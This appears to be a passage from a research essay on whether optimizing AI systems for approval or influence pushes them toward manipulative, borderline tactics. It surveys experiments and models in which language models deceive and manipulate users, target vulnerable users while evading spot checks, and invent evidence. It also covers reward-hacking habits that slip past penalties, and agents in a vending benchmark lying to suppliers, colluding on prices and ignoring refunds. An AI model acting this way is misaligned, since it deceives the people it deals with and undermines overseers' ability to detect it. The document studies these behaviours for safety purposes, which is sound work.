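Suppose an appeal to regret raises the chance of approval by 10 points for one third of reviewers and lowers it by 5 points for the rest. The average effect is zero, so a trial would find no correlation between such appeals and approval. An agent that could tell the reviewers apart would use the appeal only on the receptive third and raise approval by 3.3 points overall. If it classified each kind of reviewer correctly 90% of the time, it would gain 2.7 points. At 60% it would gain 0.7, and if it were only guessing it would gain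 nothing.

An average effect near zero is therefore reassuring about a system that cannot tell its readers apart. A reward model trained on the pooled choices of many raters, without information about who they are, mostly rewards what works on average. The danger grows when a system remembers its users or can adjust during a conversation. Evidence on how much tailoring increases persuasion is mixed. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg's team found only small gains from personalization in 2025.

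AI persuades some people more easily than others. Costello and colleagues estimated that belief in a conspiracy differed by 17.5 points depending on whether the AI argued for or against it among the least persuadable quarter of participants, and by 39.1 points among the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, and frequent users changed theirs less. These results show who is persuadable, but an agent also needs to know which message works on whom. If the same honest message worked best on everyone, differences in persuadability would give the agent no reason to manipulate.

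The best-of-n example also depends on the correlation between influence and manipulativeness among drafts for the same reader. The correlation across thousands of conversations, in which the model adapts its tactics to each person's resistance, may be much higher or lower.

### Comparing the best messages under different limits

A direct test would compare the most persuasive messages a system can find under different limits on manipulation. Each participant would have a real decision to make, and the system would write 200 drafts for them, all of equal length and with the same number of claims. One model would predict what share of well-informed judges would condemn each draft as manipulative, and another would predict the draft's influence on that participant. The researchers would randomly assign each participant a limit of 5%, 50% or 90% on the predicted share of judges who would condemn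 the draft, or no limit, and send them the draft with the highest predicted influence within that limit. A new panel of judges who knew all the facts would check whether the messages had kept to their limits.

Each looser limit permits everything that a stricter one does, so the best available message cannot become less influential as the limit loosens. If participants made the same decisions under every limit, there would be no boundary pressure. If the 90% limit produced more approvals than the 5% limit, the difference would be the system's gain from the grey zone. If it produced fewer, the system would have selected less persuasive drafts by mistake, perhaps ones that provoked a backlash.

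Another set of groups would receive drafts chosen without information about the reader. If the gain appeared only when drafts were chosen using that information, the average effect of manipulative tactics would not have revealed it. The experiment would need about 2,400 people under each limit to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 54%. That is roughly four times as many as in the groups DeepMind compared.

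## Training experiments with language models

Trials with human participants show how much a system could gain from manipulative tactics, and training experiments show whether a model learns to use them when it is rewarded for influence or approval. The model may cross the line into clear violations, drift toward the line without crossing it, or change very little. The argument about boundary pressure predicts drift when an overseer punishes only clear cases. Researchers have measured drift the least of the three outcomes, because most count clear violations.

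### Learning which users to manipulate

OpenAI changed several things at once in its GPT-4o update, so nobody could isolate the effect of users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closer to isolating it in an earlier experiment, reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which used RL to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users who rewarded it. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly.

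Both average effects and spot checks can hide this kind of targeting. If a model manipulates 2% of its users, an overseer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the behavior by adding safety training or using another language model to filter out problematic answers during training. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. A filter that removes obvious cases leaves the less obvious ones to earn the reward. The result resembles drift, but subtle manipulation is not necessarily borderline. If informed judges would all condemn an answer that the filter missed, that answer is a clear violation that escaped detection.

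### Competing for customers and votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences in sales, elections and social media. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

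These are relative increases, so disinformation could still be rare after nearly tripling. The increase in populist rhetoric is the most relevant to drift, because many people consider it a normal part of campaigning. But disinformation grew faster than populist rhetoric, so the models were not stopping at messages that were still acceptable. The audience's response determined the reward, so a false claim that won votes counted as a success.

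### An invented confession

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors. They used 1,221 cases based on trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so researchers can check whether the prosecutor invented something. The prosecutor sends three messages to a juror, played by another language model, and the juror gives a probability of guilt after each one. The reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

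The researchers used a neutral juror, whose estimate starts at 50%, and a stubborn one, whose estimate starts at 10%. Before training, the smaller of the two main models raised the stubborn juror's estimate by 49 percentage points and the larger one by 37. After 100 training steps, both models raised it by 86 points. The number of invented facts per game rose from about one to more than six, and the number of different forbidden strategies per game rose by more than a quarter.

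In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's clothes. The trained prosecutor produced a handwritten confession from one of them. The prosecutor also described surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place no later than 1913.

The inventions became more obvious as training continued. When researchers asked the models whether claims from different stages of training were true, they were less likely to accept the later inventions. An agent trying to stay just inside a prohibition would make its inventions less obvious. This prosecutor had no reason to stop in the grey zone, because its reward did not distinguish an invented confession from a real one. In the enforcement models, an agent facing a very small penalty went straight to the most manipulative message for the same reason.

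The experiment also made lying unusually effective. The juror's instructions said that the prosecutor might withhold some of the evidence, but that whatever it revealed was true. A juror who believes this has to accept an invented confession. Human readers can be more suspicious, and they may be less easily swayed by a prosecutor who announces that the probability of guilt is 98%. Still, the trained models also invented more facts when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not been trained on.

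### What the penalty left alone

Wei and colleagues then added a penalty. They divided persuasion into 42 strategies, forbade 11 of them, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden strategy that appeared in a game. Four of the forbidden strategies distort the facts, for example by misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, and include threats and telling the juror what to believe.

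After 200 steps with the penalty, the smaller model used an average of 57% fewer forbidden strategies per game, and the larger one 55% fewer. Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies. The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. Their effect on the juror grew by about a quarter during training. Without the penalty, it had grown by about three quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled for the larger one. The models did better on both measures if they first learned to imitate a more capable model's examples, which contained no forbidden strategies. Forbidden strategies then fell by 72% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger one, and the effect on the juror grew by 31% and 49%.

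The form of the penalty may help explain why distortions were harder to remove. A prosecutor loses 0.3 for inventing one fact and nothing more for inventing another five. If a false confession raises the juror's estimate by 40 percentage points, it adds 0.4 to the reward, which more than offsets the penalty. A separate penalty for each invented fact would at least give the prosecutor a reason to invent fewer.

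The other 31 strategies carried no penalty, though several are borderline, such as anchoring, time pressure, claims of scarcity, appeals to guilt or fear, and priming, which Wei and colleagues define as the subtle and often unconscious activation of thoughts. From the water company's list, favorable ordering, anchoring and the appeal to regret would go unpenalized. El-Sayed and Brown's definition of manipulative AI, by contrast, does cover anchoring. Omission isn't among the 42 strategies, and the juror already expects the prosecutor to leave things out. The invented figure would count as false information, and the implied consensus might count as misrepresentation.

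The language model that judged the games also did not count the prosecutor's doubtful statements as false information. Under its instructions, an unsupported statement counted only if it invented a specific fact that someone could check. The instructions exempted general claims of certainty, such as calling the evidence "overwhelming", and aggressive inferences from real evidence. The experiment therefore built Premise 2 into the reward.

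Some permitted strategies seem to work well. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 games and correlated each strategy with the juror's final estimate, adjusting for differences between cases, models and prompts. Misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror what to believe had some of the strongest positive correlations, but anchoring and logical appeals were also associated with higher estimates. A prosecutor that must give up its best forbidden strategies could therefore turn to better logic, anchoring or both.

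Wei and colleagues do not report how often the models used the permitted strategies after training with the penalty, so we cannot tell from their results which of these happened. They include a transcript of a penalty-trained model prosecuting the case of the stolen clothes. The model no longer uses the false confession or the video and relies instead on real evidence. It insists that nothing innocent could explain a locked room, and calls its reading "the most honest interpretation of the case". In the two messages shown, it never mentions the testimony of one defendant's wife, who said she carried the bag into the front room herself. The juror's estimate rises to 35% after the first message and 82% after the second.

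People could reasonably disagree about whether this is fair advocacy, so it is a good example of a borderline case. But one transcript is not enough to establish a trend, and a model not trained in persuasion might have left out the same testimony.

### Recognizing a lie and avoiding it

Explaining the rules to the models did much less than penalizing violations. When Wei and colleagues listed the permitted and forbidden strategies in the prompt, use of the forbidden ones fell by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. Training the models to imitate clean examples before RL reduced it by 16% to 45%. But when the researchers then rewarded the models only for changing the juror's belief, the forbidden strategies quickly returned. In one game, a model wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims, then presented a threatening letter it had made up.

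The models sometimes failed to recognize facts they had invented. As training continued, they became worse at judging whether the evidence supported a claim, especially when asked in the middle of the trial. Wei and colleagues therefore trained them to detect invented facts. The models became nearly perfect at this but used about as many forbidden strategies as before. The penalty reduced forbidden strategies without making the models much better at detecting invented facts.

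A developer therefore cannot rely on a model to avoid manipulation just because it has been taught what manipulation is. The reward may affect the model's behavior more than the lesson does, even when the model has learned the lesson well. This is a particular problem for borderline tactics, because someone must decide which of them count as manipulation before they can be penalized.

### Habits that spread until a penalty names them

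A model forbidden to use one doubtful tactic may switch to another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that adds new penalties during training. The researchers trained a language model to write a counselor's replies in mental health conversations, using a reward model that had learned which replies clinical psychologists prefer. Every five steps, a separate language model read 32 replies with their scores, looked for flaws that the reward model seemed to favor, and could add one to a list. A judge then subtracted 0.5 from a reply's reward for each listed flaw it contained.

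Without these penalties, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the method in place, the habit spread in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered it. In a similar experiment with short stories, the model without penalties ended up using the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

Beginning a counseling reply with "Okay" isn't manipulative, and it is a problem only because it happens so often, which a judge who sees one reply at a time would not notice. Some of the other penalized habits are closer to improper influence. Some replies told clients what they had realized before the clients said so themselves. In a version with longer conversations, replies steered clients toward the model's interpretations by asking them to choose between two of them.

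New habits kept appearing in the main counseling experiment, where the system added 20 penalties, the last at step 187. Several later penalties resemble earlier ones. At step 25, the system penalized replies that padded a simple exercise with unrequested scientific explanations. It added penalties for other kinds of unnecessary explanation at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177. Each time, the model may have found a kind of explanation that the existing penalties missed, much as Yudkowsky's imaginary AI moved from heroin to cocaine. Or the system may have described the same habit in different words, although it checked new penalties for duplicates. To find out, researchers would need to check whether the earlier penalties had missed the replies that led to each new one.

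Any replacement was incomplete. At the end of training, replies contained fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four when the model trained without penalties. This comparison leaves out habits that the system never listed, but the model trained with penalties also scored higher on an external benchmark for mental health conversations (3.80 versus 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 6). Two other judge models rated the same conversations and also scored it higher.

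Baldo and colleagues also tried to correct the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 pairs in which the preferred reply had none of the listed flaws and the other had at least one. When they trained the counselor against the new reward model without penalties, its benchmark score again rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. They applied their method to the new reward model and got a list of mostly different flaws. This supports the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy, though the flaws were habits of style rather than manipulation.

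### Choosing the most persuasive of twelve replies

In these experiments, language models supplied the influence or approval, or a reward model stood in for people's preferences. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured influence on people through three experiments in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with language models.

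One experiment compared two ways of making small and large versions of the open model Llama 3.1 more persuasive. In the first, the researchers trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. The second, best-of-n sampling, left the model unchanged. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

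| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |

Choosing replies for their influence made them slightly less accurate, even though nobody had asked for inaccuracy and the reward model did not reward it directly. About one more claim in every 45 was inaccurate. Accuracy is only a rough guide to manipulation, because some inaccurate claims are honest mistakes and true statements can also mislead people.

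The false claims may have been a by-product of saying more. The chosen replies added about 1.15 checkable claims to each conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. When they told the large version of Llama to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it did not become significantly more persuasive. The model had less incentive to lie to people who could doubt what they read than to Wei and colleagues' trusting juror. However, this was a weak test of whether lying helps, because the instruction produced only a few more inaccurate claims.

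Choosing among replies worked less well for commercial models, raising persuasion by only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' replies may have been more alike, leaving less to choose from. If so, a developer can reduce the pressure toward borderline behavior by making the replies more alike, though this helps only if the replies are acceptable to begin with.

Accuracy fell much more between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had changed the training, so this comparison does not show that a reward for influence caused the loss.

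### When preference training adds little

Optimization does not always make a model more influential. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 US adults read short texts about ten political issues and recorded their opinions before and after each text. The researchers first trained a small Llama model on conspiracy websites, mainly to stop it from refusing requests to persuade people. They then trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more than the other.

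| Text | Average change in opinion |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Same, then trained on persuasive arguments | 0.178 |
| Same, then given preference training | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Training the model to imitate persuasive arguments increased its effect, but preference training made no significant further difference. The results are compatible with preference training causing anything from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.06, and a gain of that size would equal most of the gain from imitation.

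This is a weak test of the boundary argument because the model had little chance to search for better messages. Its preference training used a fixed set of arguments, drawn from the same collection as the previous step, and never tested the model's own messages on readers, whereas the system in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment compared new replies at every turn. The test is also weak because Dalmiere and colleagues measured only changes in opinion. The final step could have made the model more honest or more manipulative without changing its average effect on opinion.

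Imitation helped in one of the two experiments with human readers but not in the other, which may be because the models had different earlier training. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models trained on ordinary conversations. Dalmiere and colleagues began with one trained on conspiracy websites, so learning from ordinary arguments may have corrected some of the damage.

### Looking for drift

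The experiments differ in what they could have detected as well as in what they found.

| Experiment | Most relevant measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Manipulation and deception of simulated users | Crossed the line; subtler manipulation in some filtered runs |
| El and Zou | Deception, disinformation and populist rhetoric | Crossed the line; possible drift in rhetoric |
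| Wei and colleagues, no penalty | Forbidden strategies | Crossed the line |
| Wei and colleagues, with penalty | Forbidden strategies | Crossed it less often; drift unmeasured |
| Baldo and colleagues | Unwanted habits, mostly of style | New habits appeared; little evidence about manipulation |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, choosing replies | Accuracy of claims | Small drift toward inaccuracy |
| Dalmiere and colleagues, preference training | Change in opinion | No detectable gain in influence; drift unmeasured |

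Researchers have good reason to concentrate on clear violations, which are easier to count. Wei and colleagues chose the Old Bailey cases partly because a fixed list of evidence makes fabrications easy to identify. Human reviewers agreed with 95% of the judge's verdicts on forbidden strategies in 30 games (kappa 0.81), though agreement may have been this high partly because they were checking existing verdicts instead of starting from scratch. In DeepMind's trial, the judge was much less reliable on difficult cases, which are the ones a measure of drift would have to handle.

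The Old Bailey experiment could provide such a measure with fairly small changes. Researchers would give two groups of models the same prompt, which lists the permitted and forbidden strategies. They would reward both groups for changing the juror's belief but apply the penalty to only one. The judge would count how often the models used each of the 42 strategies. If anchoring, time pressure and appeals to fear were more common in the penalized group, the penalty would have pushed the models toward doubtful tactics. If only logical appeals and accurate evidence were more common, the models would have replaced forbidden strategies with honest persuasion.

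Playing each of the 100 test cases five times would give 500 games per model, which is usually enough to detect a rise in a tactic from 30% to 40% of games. Each group would need several training runs, because two runs can differ by chance. People who had read the whole list of evidence would also have to judge the arguments, because a label such as "framing" can describe either a fair summary or a misleading one.

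## When influence is only a means to another goal

The prosecutor in the Old Bailey experiment earned its reward directly by changing the juror's mind. Few developers would deliberately reward a workplace assistant that way. They want it to complete a task, and other people affect its reward only because they can stop the task or make it harder. Suppose the water company rewards its assistant solely for the pump failures it predicts next year. If the reviewer ends the project, the assistant will predict none, so it still gains from her approval.

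Let V be the reward the assistant expects to earn if she approves, and suppose it earns nothing if she refuses. Let P(x) be the probability that she approves after reading a message with pressure x. The expected reward is then

V × P(x),

and the boundary pressure is V × P′(x), the value of approval times the extra chance of approval that one more unit of pressure buys. There is no boundary pressure if the decision doesn't affect the assistant's reward, or if no message can change the decision.

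### How much a stronger message can gain

If an honest message that presents the full evidence already wins approval 95% of the time, a message that always won approval would add only 5 percentage points, but it would add 60 points if the honest message won approval 40% of the time.

Suppose the assistant faces the random judge from the enforcement models, with s = 0.5 and a penalty of 20, and the chance of approval rises linearly from its honest level to 100% at a pressure of 10. With V = 20, each unit of pressure adds 0.1 to the expected reward in the first case and 1.2 in the second. The table shows the pressure the assistant chooses.

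| Value of approval (V) | Honest message succeeds 95% of the time | Honest message succeeds 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 200 | 4.2 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 10 |

A favorable reviewer keeps the assistant from inventing the figure only while the stakes are modest. At V = 2,000, the last 5 percentage points of approval are worth 100, five times the penalty, so the assistant invents it.

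Even weak pressure can push the assistant into borderline cases if nothing opposes it. The random judge makes each step riskier, but the rule that punishes only what 90% of judges condemn leaves every step up to 7.1 unpunished. With V = 20 and a reviewer who approves the honest message 95% of the time, going that far gains the assistant only 0.7. A perfect optimizer will still do it, but a small disincentive would stop it.

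A reviewer is often reluctant because the evidence is poor, so the pressure to sway her tends to be greatest when her doubts are best founded. The assistant could reduce this pressure by giving fewer false alarms. If that increased the honest message's chance of persuading her from 40% to 80%, implying a consensus could add at most 20 points. But improving its predictions may take the assistant months, much longer than writing a sentence that implies a consensus.

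Repeated decisions can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose the reviewer decides every month and a single refusal ends the project. If an honest message succeeds 95% of the time, the project has a 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or 54%, chance of lasting a year. A stronger message that succeeds 99% of the time raises this to 89%. If the assistant earns a reward for every month the project continues, and the project has no fixed end, the expected number of further months rises from 19 to 99. Repetition also gives the reviewer more chances to catch the assistant and stop trusting it, so the calculation holds only if she seldom learns how accurate the earlier messages were.

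If the reward stopped growing after three months, the assistant would gain nothing from later approvals. Profit has no such limit, so an agent pursuing it always gains from one more sale or a slightly lower price. The pressure toward borderline cases fades when honest advice usually succeeds and little depends on the answer, but it persists when the stakes are large, overseers are reluctant but persuadable, decisions recur, and the goal has no upper limit.

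### Which variables an agent has a reason to control

Causal influence diagrams express this reasoning without numbers. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decisions, its utility and everything else that matters, and its arrows run from causes to effects. In the assistant's diagram, one chain runs from the message to the reviewer's belief, then to her decision and the reward.

Tom Everitt and colleagues use such diagrams in *Agent Incentives* (2021) to define an instrumental control incentive, which an agent has when it gains by influencing something on the way to its goal. Let I be the information the agent has when it acts, and U the utility it gets. Let U<sub>X(a)</sub> be the utility it would get if it acted in the same way but the variable X turned out as if it had taken some other action, a. The agent has an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy,

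E[U<sub>X(a)</sub> | I] ≠ E[U | I].

Suppose the assistant's best message implies a consensus and wins approval 90% of the time. If the assistant sent the same message but the reviewer believed what the full evidence would have led her to believe, approval would fall to 40%. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive over her belief.

The diagram alone is also enough to tell whether such an incentive over X is possible. It is possible if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the utility. The path doesn't guarantee the incentive, since the assistant has nothing to gain from trying to influence a reviewer whose mind is made up.

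*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that an earlier definition also covered things an agent could not bring about. For example, the assistant would have gained from fewer false alarms during the trial, but no message can change a trial that is over. The paper also examines which variables an agent has an incentive to *respond* to. If the assistant knows that this reviewer dreads a midwinter failure, it has an incentive to adapt its message to that fear.

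The diagram's arrows have to be right, because two diagrams can imply the same probabilities even if only one shows the incentive. Records of which messages preceded which decisions may therefore not be enough to draw the correct diagram.

### Removing the reward that flows through a changed mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes training an agent so that it gets no reward for results it achieves by changing "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately, and the paper gives political beliefs as a possible example. This training removes the agent's reason to seek such changes, so designers would not have to define which changes are acceptable or, in the case of manipulation, which kinds of influence count as manipulative.

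In the simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective instead calculates what each action would earn if the person were where they would be under a default action. In that calculation, the short route stays blocked even if the agent pushes the person, so the agent takes the long route. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

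The water company could treat the reviewer's belief as delicate and make the full-evidence message the default. Training would then score each message by the reward the assistant would earn if the reviewer held the belief the default would have given her. With an honest approval rate of 40%, all seven versions score 0.4V. The assistant no longer gains by implying a consensus, but it has no incentive to report the full evidence either, since a blank page would score the same. The company would need to reward the message itself separately, for example by how completely it reports the trial's logs.

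The method works better when the agent can also earn its reward in a harmless way. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated recommender system that earned a point for each click. Showing users a topic made them more interested in it, so the system gained by making their tastes more predictable. When training calculated the reward as if users' tastes had not responded to the system, those tastes drifted less, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Training took less than 15% longer.

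Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare a manipulable but stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but withstands clumsy or rough handling. A reviewer may be less robust. If the company rewards short reports, the assistant may drop the false alarms to save space, which will mislead her even though it had no incentive to.

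Someone also has to estimate what she would have believed after the default message. For a single message, the company could send the full evidence to a random half of its reviewers and see how they decide. Farquhar and colleagues note that over a longer exchange, experiments alone cannot identify the effects the method needs, so designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

### An adviser that must be understood

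Byrnes's objection to disinterested advice applies here too, since an assistant whose reward doesn't depend on the reviewer's beliefs might produce a complete and accurate eighty-page report that she cannot follow. If the company wants clear explanations, some of the reward has to depend on what she understands.

A path-specific objective can reward the assistant for its effect on her understanding but not for its effect on her decision. The company would reward the assistant when she answers factual questions about the trial correctly, and calculate the rest of the reward using the decision she would have made after the default message.

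The choice of questions matters. Rewarding the assistant when she gives the "right" answer about whether the system is worth keeping would reward persuasion again. If the questions cover the 14 correct predictions but not the 30 false alarms, the assistant has a reason to explain only the correct predictions.

Another option protects the reviewer's standards. Farquhar and colleagues describe a proposal to learn a model of someone's preferences and freeze it, so that the agent gains nothing from later changes in the person. The reviewer could similarly write down, before she reads any message, how many correct predictions and false alarms would justify continuing. An appeal to regret could not then change her criteria, though an invented figure could still make her think the trial had met them.

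### Invented quotes in a simulated business

Negotiation is a good test of Premise 4 because a supplier's beliefs matter to a buyer only as a way to get a better deal. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test of AI agents, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model starts with $500 and bargains by email with suppliers, some of whom are adversarial. The goal has no upper limit and the decisions recur, two of the conditions under which boundary pressure persists.

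In July 2026, Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) says the model made up competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. In games against other models, it broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It recognized at one point that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed splitting up the products or setting minimum prices. It refunded customers $8.54 over six games, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol won despite refunding $655. During one game, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money by leaving refund requests unanswered, since nothing clearly penalized this.

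In a September post on three newer models, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs explains how it separates lies from hard bargaining. Asking for a low price is normal negotiation, but claiming a price history that does not exist is lying. Because models often misremember prices, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning shows that it deliberately made the number up.

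Opus 5.5 told several lies that meet this test. It once reduced the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, when it had done so for about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. It told a competing supplier that $1.00 was its current price. The competing supplier matched that price, which was 26% less than Opus 5.5 had been paying, though nobody knows what that supplier would have charged without the lie.

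Grok 4.7 hinted at a competing price before it made a false claim about one. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 whether it could "match $2.45". The word "match" suggests that somebody else charges $2.45 without saying so, much as the water company implied a consensus. Two steps later, Grok falsely told another supplier that its other wholesaler was "at" $2.45.

The invented quotes are clear lies, not the borderline messages that the argument about boundary pressure predicts. That argument assumes that an overseer punishes clear cases, but Vending-Bench scores only money, and complaints to the simulated management brought only an automated reply. The agents behaved like the one in the enforcement models whose penalty was too small, so their behavior supports Premise 4 but provides little evidence about drift.

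Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers. A model can therefore stop one kind of violation while continuing another. Opus 5 had also invented quotes, so Opus 5.5 did not necessarily replace collusion with lying.

### Does lying pay?

GPT-6 Astra was the most profitable model when it ran the business alone, finishing with $15,515 on average, and Andon Labs found that it never lied. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and came second with $14,428, followed by Opus 5 with $11,182 and Opus 5.5 with $9,235. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive tactics in that earlier model, but also weaker results than before. These models differ in much besides honesty, so their scores don't show how much any one of them gained by lying. Astra's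 result does show that an agent can do very well in this setting without deceiving suppliers.

Training studies isolate the effect of the reward better. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained as buyers and sellers who each lacked some information, and a separate model that knew all the facts judged their honesty. Under several training setups, RL that rewarded only the bargaining result made the models better at bargaining but less honest. This is the most direct support for Premise 4 because the training did not reward the models for changing anyone's beliefs. Training both sides together led to outcomes that favored sellers and left the two sides with less in total than untrained agents achieved.

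Agents may also lie because optimization finds deceptive strategies more easily than honest ones. *EvoEmo* (2025) studied price negotiations in which an evolutionary process kept the strategies with the highest payoff. It reports that this favored psychological pressure and mild deception, such as mentioning "another interested buyer". The paper suggests, but did not test, that honest cooperation can also produce good deals but is harder for the search to find. If so, a better search might make an agent more honest, contrary to what Premise 3 implies.

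Lying more does not always help an agent reach its goal. The bidding agents in *Evolving Deception* (2026) deceived in more than 84% of cases even when their instructions did not mention deception. Explicit permission to deceive raised GPT-5's deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not help it win. In longer exchanges, some strong models won 80% of the time without the permission and 66% with it. Because the agents lied in both conditions, the comparison does not show how honest agents would have done.

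Models also neglect legitimate ways to get a better deal. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), 30% of people's strategies involved listening actively and asking about the other side's concerns, compared with under 5% for every language model. Some models instead made up claims about their alternatives to the deal, and o4-mini did so most.

A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave better than it would in a real business, or it may lie more freely because there seems to be no real supplier to deceive. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Andon Labs found that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized that it was being tested and recalled details from the paper describing the test. It treated bankrupt suppliers as likely traps and customer complaints as likely exam questions. It also placed small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and bargained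 weakly.

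## Whether weak optimization and regularization keep a system clear of the line

Premise 3 requires the agent to search well. Many agents don't, including the Pakistani taxpayers who stayed just above a threshold when they could have moved below it. Developers also deliberately limit the search, most often with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

### What a KL penalty does to a borderline message

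Let p₀(m) be the probability that the starting model writes message m, p(m) the probability after training, and r(m) the message's reward. The KL divergence is the average of ln(p(m)/p₀(m)) over the messages the trained model writes, and it is zero if training has changed nothing. With a penalty of strength β, the aim of training is to maximize

average reward − β × KL divergence.

The best solution, as *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, is

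p*(m) = p₀(m) exp(r(m)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(m) = β ln(p*(m)/p₀(m)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence between p and p*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the best the model can do.

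Suppose borderline messages make up 1% of the starting model's output and earn 1 more unit of reward than the rest. Their odds start at 1 to 99, and training multiplies them by exp(1/β). Their share rises to 2.7% with β = 1, 36% with β = 0.25, and 99.6% with β = 0.1. A stronger KL penalty (a larger β) makes the increase smaller, but no value of β brings the share below 1%, because the penalty applies to change in either direction.

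Starting with a model that seldom writes borderline messages gives limited protection. In this example, borderline messages reach half of the output when β falls to 0.22. If they had started at one in a million, β would have to fall to 0.07. Making the messages 10,000 times rarer therefore offsets only a threefold reduction in the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting probabilities as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so enough reward can outweigh almost any starting probability.

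Suppose the overseer also punishes clear cases in the water company example. The seven messages are evenly spaced on the pressure scale from 0 to 10, influence equals pressure, and the 90% rule imposes a penalty of 20 on the last two. The starting shares are invented.

| Version | Starting share | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 60% | 46% | 2% | under 0.1% |
| Favorable ordering | 25% | 27% | 5% | under 0.1% |
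| Omission | 8% | 12% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Anchoring | 4% | 8% | 23% | 7% |
| Regret | 2% | 6% | 61% | 93% |
| Implied consensus | 0.9% | 0.07% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Invented figure | 0.1% | 0.01% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The punished messages become rarer than they were before training, and as the KL penalty weakens, the appeal to regret, which is the strongest unpunished message, becomes the most common. An overseer who counted only clear violations would see steady improvement.

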